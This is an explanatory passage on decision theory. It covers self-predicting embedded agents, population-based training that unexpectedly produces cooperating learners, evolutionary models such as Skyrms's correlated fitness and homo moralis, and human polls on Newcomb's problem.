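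### Agents that predict themselves

These learners cooperate only if something in their training connects their acts to the copy's. Another design has the agent work out the connection for itself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a theory of "embedded" agents, which predict their own acts as well as what they will observe. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and updates them on what it observes. An embedded agent has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own policy, and it also updates them on what it does. For a universe *u* and an act *a*,

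P(u | a) = P(u) · P(a | u) / P(a)

An agent's universe may contain similar agents, so its act can be evidence about how they act. Meulemans and colleagues have the agent update its beliefs on each possible act and choose the one with the best expected consequences, which is EDT.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The example also works with a less exact copy, if the agent assigns a probability *x* to its partner choosing differently, whichever act the agent takes. Cooperating then has an expected value of 2(1 − x) and defecting 1 + 2x, so the agent cooperates if *x* is below one quarter. It therefore cooperates with an exact copy, where *x* is 0, and defects against an unrelated partner who cooperates half the time, where *x* is one half.

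Meulemans and colleagues measure the connection between an agent's policy and its environment by their mutual information, the same quantity Griffiths used for causal specificity. If the agent starts out thinking that it is equally likely to cooperate or defect, an exact copy gives one bit of mutual information. Cooperation becomes worthwhile at about 0.19 bits. They also prove that if an agent's starting beliefs treat its policy and its environment as independent, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, however well it predicts itself. So an engineer who uses separate models for the agent and the world could build an agent that predicts its own acts and still defects. They show that a starting belief that favours simpler universes always contains some connection, because a universe of similar agents takes less information to describe.

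The theory also predicts how such agents behave in the long run, provided that their starting beliefs give some probability to the true universe, which includes the agents themselves. For ordinary agents, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) had shown that certain learners that come to predict one another end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Embedded agents instead approach a state in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'. But those beliefs may be wrong about acts that the agents no longer take. For example, an agent that always cooperates with its copy no longer observes what the copy does when the agent itself defects, so its expectation that the copy would defect too comes from its starting beliefs.

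These are theorems about idealised agents, and the universal version of the agent would need unlimited computing power. Meulemans and colleagues liken these agents to language models, which also predict acts and observations with a single model. They chose EDT partly because such models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. But they point out that developers usually use the predictive model only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, not to forecast the results of acts. Rewards may therefore train a language model to defect even though its original predictions connected its choices to a copy's.

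### An outer loop that selects among learners

Developers often train several learners in an inner loop, then use an outer optimization loop to compare them and keep the better ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that adding an outer loop could turn defectors into cooperators without changing the game or its rewards.

In one game, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers its reward by ½ in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next.

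| Previous act | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

A learner that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, and one that always defects averages −½. If *p* is the probability of cooperating, the slope of the average reward with respect to *p* is −½ if the previous act is held fixed and +½ if the same policy also chose the previous act. Krueger and colleagues used a simple policy gradient that credited each act only with the current round's reward. They wanted the learner to defect, because a learner that pursues only its current reward has no incentive to change its future situation. Without an outer loop, the learners almost always did.

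Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which developers use to adjust settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of learners from the best-scoring 20 percent and slightly changes every learner's settings. The researchers used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated. The outer loop scored each learner only on its reward in the last round of the interval, so the researchers had not specified future reward as a goal.

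They identify two likely reasons. First, the outer loop works over a longer period than the inner loop. Within an interval, a learner that cooperated earlier is in a better position at the end, so the outer loop tends to copy it. But cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single round, which this can't explain. Second, a learner's current policy is correlated with its previous act. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so its reward is higher. A cooperator that switches to defection earns ½ in the first round after switching and may get copied, but if it keeps defecting, it earns −½ in every later round, while steady cooperators earn 0.

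To separate these reasons, Krueger and colleagues ran two further experiments. In one, they replaced the outer loop with a policy gradient that maximised the summed reward over the interval, and cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one round. In the other, they removed the outer loop and used an ε-greedy Q-learner that ignored later rewards. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Its values for the two acts stayed almost equal because its records of cooperation came mostly from rounds after it had cooperated, and its records of defection mostly from rounds after it had defected. Bell's ε-greedy learner kept one-boxing because its records were mixed in a similar way. Krueger and colleagues started the Q-learner with one artificial memory of mutual defection and a cooperative first state. Without them, it always learned to defect.

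Only the correlation effect resembles EDT. A causal decision theorist who cares about later rounds would also cooperate in this game, because the act in one round causes the reward in the next. The experiment is still good evidence that the optimizer can change a disposition when the objective and environment stay the same. An engineer who adds population-based training to find a better learning rate could cause that change without expecting it.

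Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner receives the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level without an outer loop, though with 10 learners and one-round intervals they still saw it up to 20 percent of the time. Among the Q-learners, no run ended up mostly cooperating. Swapping didn't work in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests shift faster and further. They suggest that it works poorly there because the simulated audiences grow apart, and what works for one audience may not work for another.

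A developer who trains several systems and releases the best one is running an outer loop by hand, and which one she releases depends on whom the candidates play. Suppose half of her systems always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and half always defect. If she scores each system against a copy of itself, the cooperators get 3 and the defectors get 1, so she releases a cooperator. If she scores each one against randomly chosen candidates, the cooperators average 1.5 and the defectors average 3, so she releases a defector.

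## How natural selection favours some ways of deciding

Natural selection resembles training many systems and keeping the highest scorers, except that nobody runs it. Individuals inherit dispositions, and those that lead to more offspring become more common. The score is reproductive success, which depends on how a disposition does over whole lives, so natural selection is a form of policy-level selection. Philosophers and economists have built models to work out when it favours cooperating with one's own kind or taking one box. Some of their formulas closely resemble EDT, but it is less clear whether selection favours a decision theory or a goal.

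### Replicator dynamics

The replicator dynamics is a rule for how the shares of different types change in a large population. Suppose a share *x* of the population always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, the rest always defect, and children behave as their parents did. Let F_C and F_D be the average number of children that cooperators and defectors have, which biologists call their fitness. In the next generation, the share of cooperators is

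x′ = x · F_C / [x · F_C + (1 − x) · F_D]

The expression in brackets is the average fitness of the whole population, so a type becomes more common exactly when it does better than average. If the share changes continuously, the rule becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x) · (F_C − F_D)

The expression for the change in the parcel cart's stored number has the same form, with the difference between the corridors' rewards in place of the difference in fitness.

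Fitness can depend on how common each type is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives R. A. Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio as an example. The scarcer sex has more offspring on average, so the population moves towards equal numbers of males and females. In 1972, John Maynard Smith introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, one that does better than any rare alternative once nearly everyone follows it.

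The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2007) points out that the dynamics can equally describe cultural evolution or social learning, so the types need not be genetic. In *Reply to critics* (1999), he defended the replicator dynamics as a model of people imitating one another. In that model, a type's "children" are the people who copy it.

### Fitness when like meets like

Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, showed how the formula for fitness changes when individuals don't meet at random. In his prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.9 if both cooperate and 0.6 if both defect. A lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose half the population cooperates. If everyone has an even chance of meeting either type, the average payoffs are

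cooperation: 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.45
defection: 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.80

By the replicator rule, the share of cooperators falls from 50 to 36 percent in one generation. Now suppose that everyone has a 0.9 chance of meeting their own type:

cooperation: 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.81
defection: 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.64

The share of cooperators rises to about 56 percent instead, although any given partner would still have yielded more to a defector.

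Write V(b, a) for the fitness that strategy *b* earns against strategy *a*. With random pairing, the fitness of *b* is

F(b) = Σₐ P(a) · V(b, a)

and with correlated pairing it is

F(b) = Σₐ P(a | b) · V(b, a)

where P(a | b) is the chance of meeting an *a*-player for someone who plays *b*. This has the form of EDT's expected utility, with the partner's strategy as the unknown state. In *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (2002), Skyrms associates the formula for random pairing with Leonard Savage, whose theory of choice weights outcomes by unconditional probabilities, and the formula for correlated pairing with Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* set out what is now called EDT. In this game CDT agrees with Savage, because a player's act can't influence her partner's strategy.

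To find how much correlation cooperation needs, let *m* be the chance of meeting one's own type. Cooperation earns 0.9m and defection earns (1 − m) + 0.6m, so cooperation does better if

0.9m > 1 − 0.4m

which means that *m* must exceed 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

This threshold applies only while the population is evenly split. Every cooperator who meets a defector is also a partner whom that defector meets, so if one type is rarer, the two can't both have the same chance of meeting their own kind (unless that chance is 1). A measure of assortment avoids the problem. Let *e* be the difference between a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator and a defector's chance of doing so. A cooperator then meets a cooperator with probability x + e(1 − x) and a defector meets one with probability (1 − e)x. With Skyrms's payoffs,

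F_C − F_D = 0.9e − 0.6 + 0.5(1 − e)x

The 0.9 chance in an evenly split population corresponds to *e* = 0.8. At that level the difference is positive for every *x*, so cooperators take over from any starting share, as they do whenever *e* exceeds two thirds. If *e* is below one quarter, defectors take over. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting share. At *e* = 0.5, for example, cooperators take over only if they begin with more than 60 percent of the population.

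Skyrms proved two more general results in 1994. First, selection can favour a strictly dominated strategy, one that does worse than some alternative against every possible partner. Second, if everyone meets only their own type (perfect correlation), selection must favour the strategy that does best against itself. He also found that a variant of ratifiability is the right way to extend evolutionary stability to correlated encounters.

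Correlation can have many sources, including kinship, staying close to one's birthplace, and detecting or signalling one's type. Skyrms quotes the biologist William Hamilton, who thought it made no difference whether altruists live together because they are related, because they recognise each other, or because a gene affects both their altruism and their choice of habitat.

### Scoring types and choosing acts

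The probabilities in Skyrms's formula are frequencies in a population, not anyone's beliefs. An insect can cooperate with its sisters without having beliefs about them, so we can't conclude from the formula that selection produces individuals who reason by EDT.

Selection also compares types, whereas a standard EDT agent compares acts. Consider a cooperator in the population where everyone has a 0.9 chance of meeting their own type. If she defected just once, without affecting whom she met, she could expect 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.96 instead of 0.81. An EDT agent who knew that she belonged to the cooperating type could calculate this too, because once she knew her type, her act would give her no further evidence about her partner. (Eells's argument that EDT recommends two-boxing relies on the same kind of self-knowledge.) But if her descendants inherit the habit of defecting, they will mostly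 meet other defectors and average 0.64. Selection responds to this average, whereas action-level learning would respond to the 0.96 from a single defection. Skyrms's formula is therefore closest to the evidential version of policy-level decision theory.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (1998), D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny report a remark by the philosopher Elliott Sober that cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can evolve when partners are correlated, even though defecting is still rational. On that view, correlation explains why cooperators are common but doesn't give any of them a reason to cooperate.

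### Predictable types in Newcomb's problem

Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, modelled selection on decision rules directly. In their model, members of two populations, predictors and "predictees", meet at random and play a version of Newcomb's problem. Predictors can observe a predictee's type and so foresee her choice. One type of predictee follows what Albert and Heiner call the Backtracking Principle, which means she takes her own predictability into account when she calculates expected utilities, and she takes one box. The other type ignores her predictability and takes both boxes. Given that predictees are predictable, evolution favours the type that follows the Backtracking Principle.

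With the payoffs from Bell's version (10 or nothing in the opaque box, 5 in the transparent one) and predictors who are right 90 percent of the time, one-boxers average 9 and two-boxers 6. If payoffs measure fitness, the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers grows by half in every generation. If one-boxers start as 1 percent of the population, they become a majority after 12 generations. Unlike the cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, they don't need to meet each other to do well, because their payoffs depend on the predictor and not on how common one-boxers are.

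Albert and Heiner add a causal analysis to show that their result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. The predicted agent's type exists before the prediction and influences both the prediction and the choice. This makes their result weaker evidence for EDT than it may seem, because updateless CDT also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, for much the same reason. Updateless CDT has more difficulty matching the behaviour of Skyrms's correlated cooperators, because a cooperator's type needn't cause her partner's. Two siblings, for example, may have inherited their types from the same parent.

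The model also depends on predictors being able to tell the types apart. Suppose a third type, the mimic, looked just like a backtracker but took both boxes. At 90 percent accuracy, mimics would average 5 + 9 = 14 and outcompete both other types, at least until predictors learned to spot them. How long one-boxing lasted would then depend on how fast predictors improved at detecting mimics relative to how fast mimics improved at hiding.

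### Selection on goals

Economists have more often asked which goals selection favours, while assuming that individuals pursue their goals rationally. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), Alger and Weibull answered this question for pairs of individuals who play a symmetric game and don't know each other's goals. Each individual's type can be almost any utility function. Individuals act to maximise their utility, but their number of offspring depends on a separate, objective payoff. So individuals can enjoy fairness or hate losing, but their type spreads only if acting on those feelings earns a high payoff.

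Write π(x, y) for the payoff from playing *x* against *y*, and let *k* be the level of assortment when one of the two types is very rare. Alger and Weibull found that the evolutionarily stable goal is to maximise

(1 − k) · π(x, y) + k · π(x, x)

The first term is the individual's own payoff, given what her partner does. The second is what she would get if her partner acted as she does, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's principle of acting only on rules you could want everyone to follow. They call someone with a goal of this form *homo moralis*. If *k* is 0, she is the selfish *homo oeconomicus* of economics textbooks, and if *k* is 1, she cares only about the second term.

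To see why the weight equals the assortment, suppose nearly everyone plays *y* and a few mutants play *x*. A mutant meets another mutant with probability *k* and an ordinary member of the population otherwise, so her average payoff is exactly the expression above. If the ordinary members already choose whatever maximises this expression, no mutant can do better. As Alger and Weibull put it, moral preferences with the right weight "preempt mutants".

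With Skyrms's payoffs, someone with this goal who expects her partner to cooperate gets a utility of 0.9 from cooperating and 1 − 0.4k from defecting, so she cooperates if *k* is above one quarter. If she expects her partner to defect, she gets 0.9k from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting, so she cooperates only if *k* is above two thirds. The same two thresholds appear in the replicator dynamics, where cooperators can resist a few defectors if assortment is above one quarter, and a few cooperators can invade a population of defectors if it is above two thirds.

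The result rules out other goals only if they lead to different behaviour. If *k* is 0.1 in this dilemma, *homo moralis* and *homo oeconomicus* both defect and have equally many children, so selection can't favour one over the other. Alger and Weibull therefore claim stability only against types that would behave differently, and only where *homo moralis* has a single best response to the behaviour she meets in a population of her own type.

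### A counterexample and a repair

In 2020, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, published a counterexample to this central result, together with a way to repair it. They also showed that the result no longer holds if players can settle into mixed equilibria, where they randomise between acts, or coordinate on asymmetric ones, where they take different roles. With mixed equilibria, according to *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. A regular altruist adds her partner's payoff to her own, with a weight equal to the assortment:

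π(x, y) + k · π(y, x)

Akdeniz and colleagues returned to the dispute in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (2023), noting Alger and Weibull's claim that moral and altruistic preferences differ sharply.

Alger and Weibull also corrected the part of their 2016 theorem on when other goals are unstable. Its proof assumed that certain sets were non-empty, which the theorem's conditions didn't guarantee. In *Evolution and Kantian morality* (2022), they proved instability under a stronger assumption.

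These corrections matter more for identifying which goal evolution instils than for predicting how individuals behave, because the weight in both candidate goals equals the assortment.

### Whether the assumed correlation is realistic

These cooperators all depend on meeting their own type more often than they would by chance. D'Arms and colleagues questioned that assumption in another of Skyrms's models, which he used to explain why people divide things equally. In the model, two players each demand a third, a half or two thirds of a cake without consulting each other. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, each player gets what she demanded. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

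With random pairing, demanding half usually takes over, but a substantial range of starting populations end up split evenly between greedy players, who demand two thirds, and modest ones, who demand one third. Both types then average a third of a cake. A lone fair player averages a quarter, because she gets her half only when paired with a modest player, so demanding half can't spread. When Skyrms gave every type an assortment of at least 0.2, this split almost disappeared.

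D'Arms and colleagues objected that not every type has a reason to seek out its own kind. Fair players do, but modest players get their third from anyone and greedy players get nothing from each other. So they ran simulations in which only the fair players had an assortment of 0.2, and the greedy-modest split reappeared. The range of starting populations that led to the split grew by about 67 percent when greedy players avoided each other to the same degree, and by roughly another 13 percent when being choosy about partners carried a penalty.

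Fair players need greedy players to meet each other, because greedy players then earn less and become rarer, which leaves more modest partners for everyone else. If every type has an assortment of 0.2, the split between greedy and modest players settles at 37.5 percent greedy, and a rare fair player earns 0.35 on average, which is enough to spread. If only fair players assort, the split stays even and a rare fair player earns 0.30 on average, which is too little.

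The same worry applies to the prisoner's dilemma. A defector gets 1 against a cooperator and 0.6 against another defector, so defectors have a reason to avoid each other and look for cooperators. D'Arms and colleagues accept that genes cluster in biological populations, and that children who learn from the same parents tend to meet each other and behave alike. But Skyrms wanted an explanation that also covered people who choose their strategies by reasoning about what others will do, and such people may have good reason to do the opposite of their neighbours.

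The objection is about whether the correlation was positive in the populations where human dispositions evolved, and how large it was. It doesn't count against the EDT-like formula for fitness, which also holds when individuals pair with their own type less often than chance. In that case, the formula gives cooperation a lower fitness than it would have under random pairing.

Newton (2017) found that Alger and Weibull's main result fails if the level of assortment can also evolve. Behaviour is then stable only if no player could earn more by changing alone and no other arrangement would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. In a single prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation fails the first condition and mutual defection fails the second. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that when individuals choose their partners, some preferences create assortment because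 those who hold them seek each other out and then play efficiently. When people can't see each other's preferences, this happens only if they have a strong preference for their own kind, which the paper calls parochialism.

### Inclusive fitness and causal reasoning

The philosopher Johannes Martens replies differently to the evidential reading. He argues that a maximiser who uses Savage's formula, and so ignores correlation, also fits what selection favours, as long as her payoffs count inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness is Hamilton's measure of reproductive success, which leaves out the help an individual receives and adds the help she gives, weighted by how closely related she is to those she helps.

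The argument works neatly when cooperating costs the cooperator *c* and gives her partner *b*, whatever the partner does. Let *R* be the assortment, the difference between a cooperator's and a defector's chances of meeting a cooperator. Skyrms showed in 2002 that cooperators then have more offspring than defectors if

R · b − c > 0

This is Hamilton's rule, which Skyrms derived from Jeffrey's formula. Skyrms reads *b* as the help that a cooperator receives, and *R* as how much more of it she can expect than a defector can. Hamilton reads *b* as the help that she gives, and *R* as how much her partner's offspring count towards her score. The two calculations agree because an average cooperator gives other cooperators as much help as she gets from them.

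Textbook versions of inclusive fitness can go wrong when payoffs don't divide neatly into a cost and a benefit. Skyrms imagined a dilemma between clones in which both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. Clones always act alike, so cooperation has a fitness of 3 and defection 2. But if each player simply adds her clone's payoff to her own, the total is 6 when both cooperate, 4 when both defect, and 8 when only one defects.

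| | Clone defects | Clone cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 4 | 8 |
| Cooperate | 8 | 6 |

A causal reasoner with these totals would cooperate if she expected her clone to defect, and defect if she expected her clone to cooperate. Skyrms concludes that relatedness should multiply differences between payoffs instead of whole payoffs. His corrected method gives the right fitnesses, but the correction depends on how common each type is, so the method no longer looks much like a fixed concern for relatives.

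*Homo moralis* handles this case better. With *k* equal to 1, her utility is 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting whatever her clone does, so she cooperates even if she reasons causally.

Regular altruists can do as well if the clones can randomise independently. If both cooperate with probability *q*, each averages 2 + 4q − 3q², which is highest when *q* is two thirds. *Homo moralis* would choose that mixture. It is also an equilibrium for two altruists who reason causally, because when one of them cooperates two thirds of the time, the other's total is the same whichever act she takes. This is consistent with what Akdeniz and colleagues found for mixed equilibria.

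### A goal or a theory

The same cooperative behaviour therefore has several explanations. In the game with a fixed cost and benefit, the following individuals all cooperate in exactly the same cases.

| What she cares about | How she decides | She cooperates if |
|---|---|---|
| Her own payoff | EDT | R · b > c |
| Her own payoff plus *R* times her partner's | CDT | R · b > c |
| The *homo moralis* goal with k = R | CDT | R · b > c |

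The ambiguity is especially clear with *Homo moralis*, because her utility can also be read as a selfish person's expected payoff. On that reading, *k* is the probability that her partner does whatever she does, and π(x, x) is what she gets when that happens. Alger and Weibull treat *k* as part of her values, but a follower of EDT could treat it as one of her beliefs.

Whether selection favours a decision theory or a goal in a model depends largely on what the model's designers allowed to vary. In Albert and Heiner's model, the agents being predicted differ in how they calculate expected utility, so selection favours a decision rule. Alger and Weibull's individuals all choose a best response while treating other people's strategies as fixed, as CDT would, but they differ in their utility functions, so selection favours a goal.

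Selection does rule out some combinations. Suppose an individual both follows EDT and gives her partner's payoff a weight of *R*. She counts the correlation twice, once in what she expects to receive and once in how much she cares, and she cooperates if

2R · b > (1 + R²) · c

If *R* is one half, she will cooperate at a cost of up to 80 percent of the benefit, although cooperating raises her fitness only when the cost is below 50 percent. Someone who cares only about her own payoff and follows CDT never cooperates, even when cooperating would raise her fitness. Selection therefore acts on the combination of goal and decision theory, and it can compensate for a change in one by changing the other.

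Two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour might still use different amounts of energy. A brain that estimates correlations may need more energy than one that feels affection for relatives, and selection would then favour the one that needs less. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, study disadvantages of this kind for preferences that take other individuals' fitness into account.

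The mechanisms also lead to different behaviour towards a stranger who is certain to defect, just as training on summed rewards and training with the joint slope can. A selfish follower of EDT defects, while a follower of CDT who gives her partner's payoff enough weight cooperates. Selection could have favoured one over the other only if human ancestors often met such strangers and could recognise them. An experimenter can test for the difference by telling people whom they are playing.

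## Human choices in Newcomb-like cases, and how far the comparison with training holds

People may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because they care about their opponent or because their own choice is evidence about hers. Telling them her move before they choose can help distinguish these motives, because they may still care about her but their choice no longer gives them evidence about what she did. *Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) reports an experiment close to this test, in which students played against unseen opponents and were sometimes told the opponent's move before they chose. Students cooperated in 3 percent of games when they knew the opponent had competed, in 16 percent when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and in 37 percent when they didn't know.

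A player who follows CDT and cares only about her own payoff never cooperates, so such players can't account for the 37 percent, but equally selfish players who follow EDT can. In a typical game, each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both competed. If only one competed, that player got 85 and the other got 25. If *r* is the probability that the opponent makes the same choice as the EDT player, her expected points are 25 + 50*r* from cooperating and 85 − 55*r* from competing, so she cooperates if *r* is above about 0.57. Once she knows the opponent's move, she competes, because competing earns her 10 more points if the opponent cooperated and 5 more if the opponent competed.

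Shafir and Tversky thought that people who don't know the opponent's move often fail to work through each possibility in turn. They also suggested "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence the opponent's without believing that it can. They didn't conclude that people follow EDT. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found the effect again when players stated their own beliefs about the other's move. She also found it in a game that wasn't a dilemma, so part of it may come from a general difficulty with uncertainty. Attempts to replicate related work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, covers a companion paper by Shafir and Tversky about gambles. A 2021 team reproduced only one of that paper's two results.

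### Polls on Newcomb's problem

Shafir and Tversky also gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor was a fictitious computer program that used a database. About two thirds took one box, though with so few people the true share could be from a half to nearly 80 percent. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports this result along with two older ones, and adds two experiments on American online workers.

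Larger polls have surveyed particular audiences. In *The Obvious Problem That No One Can Agree On*, a 2026 video for the science channel Veritasium, Yost and Mebius report a poll of their viewers and an earlier one by the *Guardian*. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* gives a 2012 count for LessWrong, an online forum about rationality where Yudkowsky's views on decision theory are well known. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. The overall figures for philosophers come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, and those for decision theorists come from a blog post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

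| Who answered | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% | 26% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson's participants, 1979 | 19 | 89% | 11% |
| Shafir and Tversky's participants, 1992 | 40 | 65% | 35% |
| LessWrong users who picked a side, 2012 | 804 | 90% | 10% |
| *Guardian* readers, 2016 | over 31,000 | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
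| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Veritasium viewers, 2026 | over 24,000 | about 67% | about 33% |
| Online workers, first experiment | 99 | 85% | 15% |
| Online workers, second experiment | 92 | 34% | 66% |

(The philosophers' percentages don't add up to 100 because some were undecided or gave another answer. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough.)

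*A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* summarises a review by Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, who found that philosophers lean towards two boxes and other groups towards one, and that the largest polls come closest to an even split. The later Veritasium poll is an exception, as it was large but less evenly split. None of these large polls used a random sample of the public, and *Scientific American*'s readers had just read an argument for each side.

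Decision theorists and LessWrong users have both argued about the problem at length and give nearly opposite answers, so more thought doesn't reliably push people to one side. The blog post suggests, with low confidence, that exposure to the culture of analytic philosophy encourages two-boxing. Among the specialisms it lists, only aesthetics and ancient philosophy favoured one box, and each had fewer than 20 respondents. The difference could also arise because people join communities that share their views. Either way, a disposition that selection had firmly fixed in everyone should vary less between communities.

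### Wording and stakes

The two experiments with online workers give the best reason to doubt that most people have a settled answer to Newcomb's problem. Participants imagined a game show whose host offered them $1,000. Before the show, a machine that had never been wrong in 2 million predictions had put $1 million in their bank account if it predicted that they would refuse the offer. Refusing corresponds to one-boxing. The share who refused fell from 85 percent in the first experiment to 34 percent in the second.

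The experimenters had changed three things. They added a sentence to explain that the machine collects information about contestants before the show. They asked four comprehension questions instead of two, and the new ones covered what happens when the machine is wrong. They also recruited from a different website. The paper suggests that the questions probably mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had described a similar source of information and still found that most people took one box. It also suggests that people tend to treat a very strong correlation as causal, and that thinking about wrong predictions stops them from doing so.

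That explanation is plausible, but the design can't separate the effects of the three changes. Questions about the machine's mistakes might also push people towards two-boxing, just as questions about its successes push them towards one-boxing. In that case, neither version would show what people thought beforehand. Both experiments also excluded about 71 percent of participants for failing checks or comprehension questions, so the results come from an unusually careful minority.

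The two-boxers didn't reason like causal decision theorists, either, although they made the choice that CDT recommends. In defending that choice, Joyce argues that an agent should take the thousand but would be glad to learn that she had refused it, because people who refuse are nearly always rich. The experimenters asked participants to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice, and in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers would have preferred to learn that they had taken the thousand.

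A change of answer when the stakes change is weaker evidence of instability. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick proposed giving some weight to both theories. Let *w* be the weight on EDT, *c* the predictor's accuracy, *B* the prize in the opaque box and *t* the amount in the transparent one. EDT prefers one-boxing by (2c − 1)B − t, and CDT prefers two-boxing by *t*, so the combined theory recommends one-boxing if

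w · (2c − 1) · B > t

With 90 percent accuracy and the usual prizes, a weight of 0.125 percent on EDT is enough to make someone one-box. Someone who gives EDT a weight of 10 percent will one-box until the transparent box holds $80,000 and two-box above that, even though her disposition hasn't changed.

The usual prizes also make one-boxing poor evidence that someone follows EDT. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports an argument by the philosopher Dilip Ninan that a reasonable person might give some small probability to her choice affecting what is in the box. If she thinks there is more than a 0.1 percent chance that her choice fully determines the contents, she should take one box even under CDT. A poll that used $400,000 and $1 million would give better evidence.

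### Guilt and anger as commitments

In everyday life, people guess whether others will cheat or retaliate, much as the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts a player's choice. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that guilt and anger evolved partly because they make people predictable in useful ways. In one of his examples, Smith covets Jones's $200 briefcase. If Smith steals it, Jones can recover it by going to court, but he will lose $300 in earnings. If Jones only weighs the costs, he will let the matter drop, and Smith can steal the briefcase safely. If theft would make Jones angry enough to go to court at a loss, and Smith can tell, Smith leaves the briefcase alone. Jones then loses no earnings, because he never has to go to court.

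After a theft, CDT and EDT agree that a Jones who cares only about money should stay out of court. An angry Jones goes to court anyway, as a policy-level theory would recommend, but he hasn't compared any policies. Guilt can similarly counteract temptation. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating doesn't cheat even when she could get away with it, which makes her a good partner. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* makes the related point that freedom to choose partners gives people a reason to advertise their own cooperativeness and to assess other people's.

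These emotions benefit a person only if others can detect them, and someone who could fake them would benefit even more. Frank pointed to signs that people find hard to control, such as blushing. In a later experiment by Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, strangers who had talked for half an hour predicted one another's choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance.

Frank still expected honest people, who cooperate, and dishonest people, who defect, to coexist. Suppose two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. A cooperator can give up 1 to find a partner she knows to be a cooperator, which leaves her with 3, or she can accept a random partner, which earns her on average 4 times the share of cooperators in the population. When that share is above three quarters, checking isn't worth it,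 and defectors prosper. When it is below, cooperators check, and defectors can pair only with each other. The population settles at about three quarters cooperators.

If Frank is right, selection produced feelings about theft, broken promises and other people's faces, and didn't need to produce an understanding of prediction. A sealed box on a game show may not arouse those feelings. The two-boxer in Yost and Mebius's video says he would take one box if he could speak to the computer before its prediction, because staying true to his word matters to him. An economist could describe him as a follower of CDT with an unusual goal, but however he is described, his sense of honour leads him to one-box only when the situation involves a promise. Polls about Newcomb's problem may therefore be weak evidence about the dispositions that selection produced.

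### What developers can do that selection couldn't

The most obvious difference between developers and natural selection is that developers have foresight. Selection can only keep what has already worked. A developer can decide that she wants a system to cooperate with its copies before any copies exist, and in a simple game she can calculate which update will produce that cooperation. This gives her more control than selection had, but only if she knows which settings lead to which dispositions. Krueger and colleagues, for example, wanted learners that defected, but often got cooperators once they added an outer loop. A developer also has no foresight about questions she has never considered.

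Training also gives feedback much faster than natural selection does. In the example based on Albert and Heiner's model, one-boxers took 12 generations to become a majority, or about 300 years for humans. A small learner can play 12 rounds of Newcomb's problem in well under a second. A developer can therefore try many settings and correct her mistakes, at least with small systems. But quick feedback usually means scoring single acts, as the policy gradient that learned to two-box did, whereas selection scores whole lives. Speed gives an attentive developer more control, but an inattentive one may quickly train in a disposition that selection would have eliminated.

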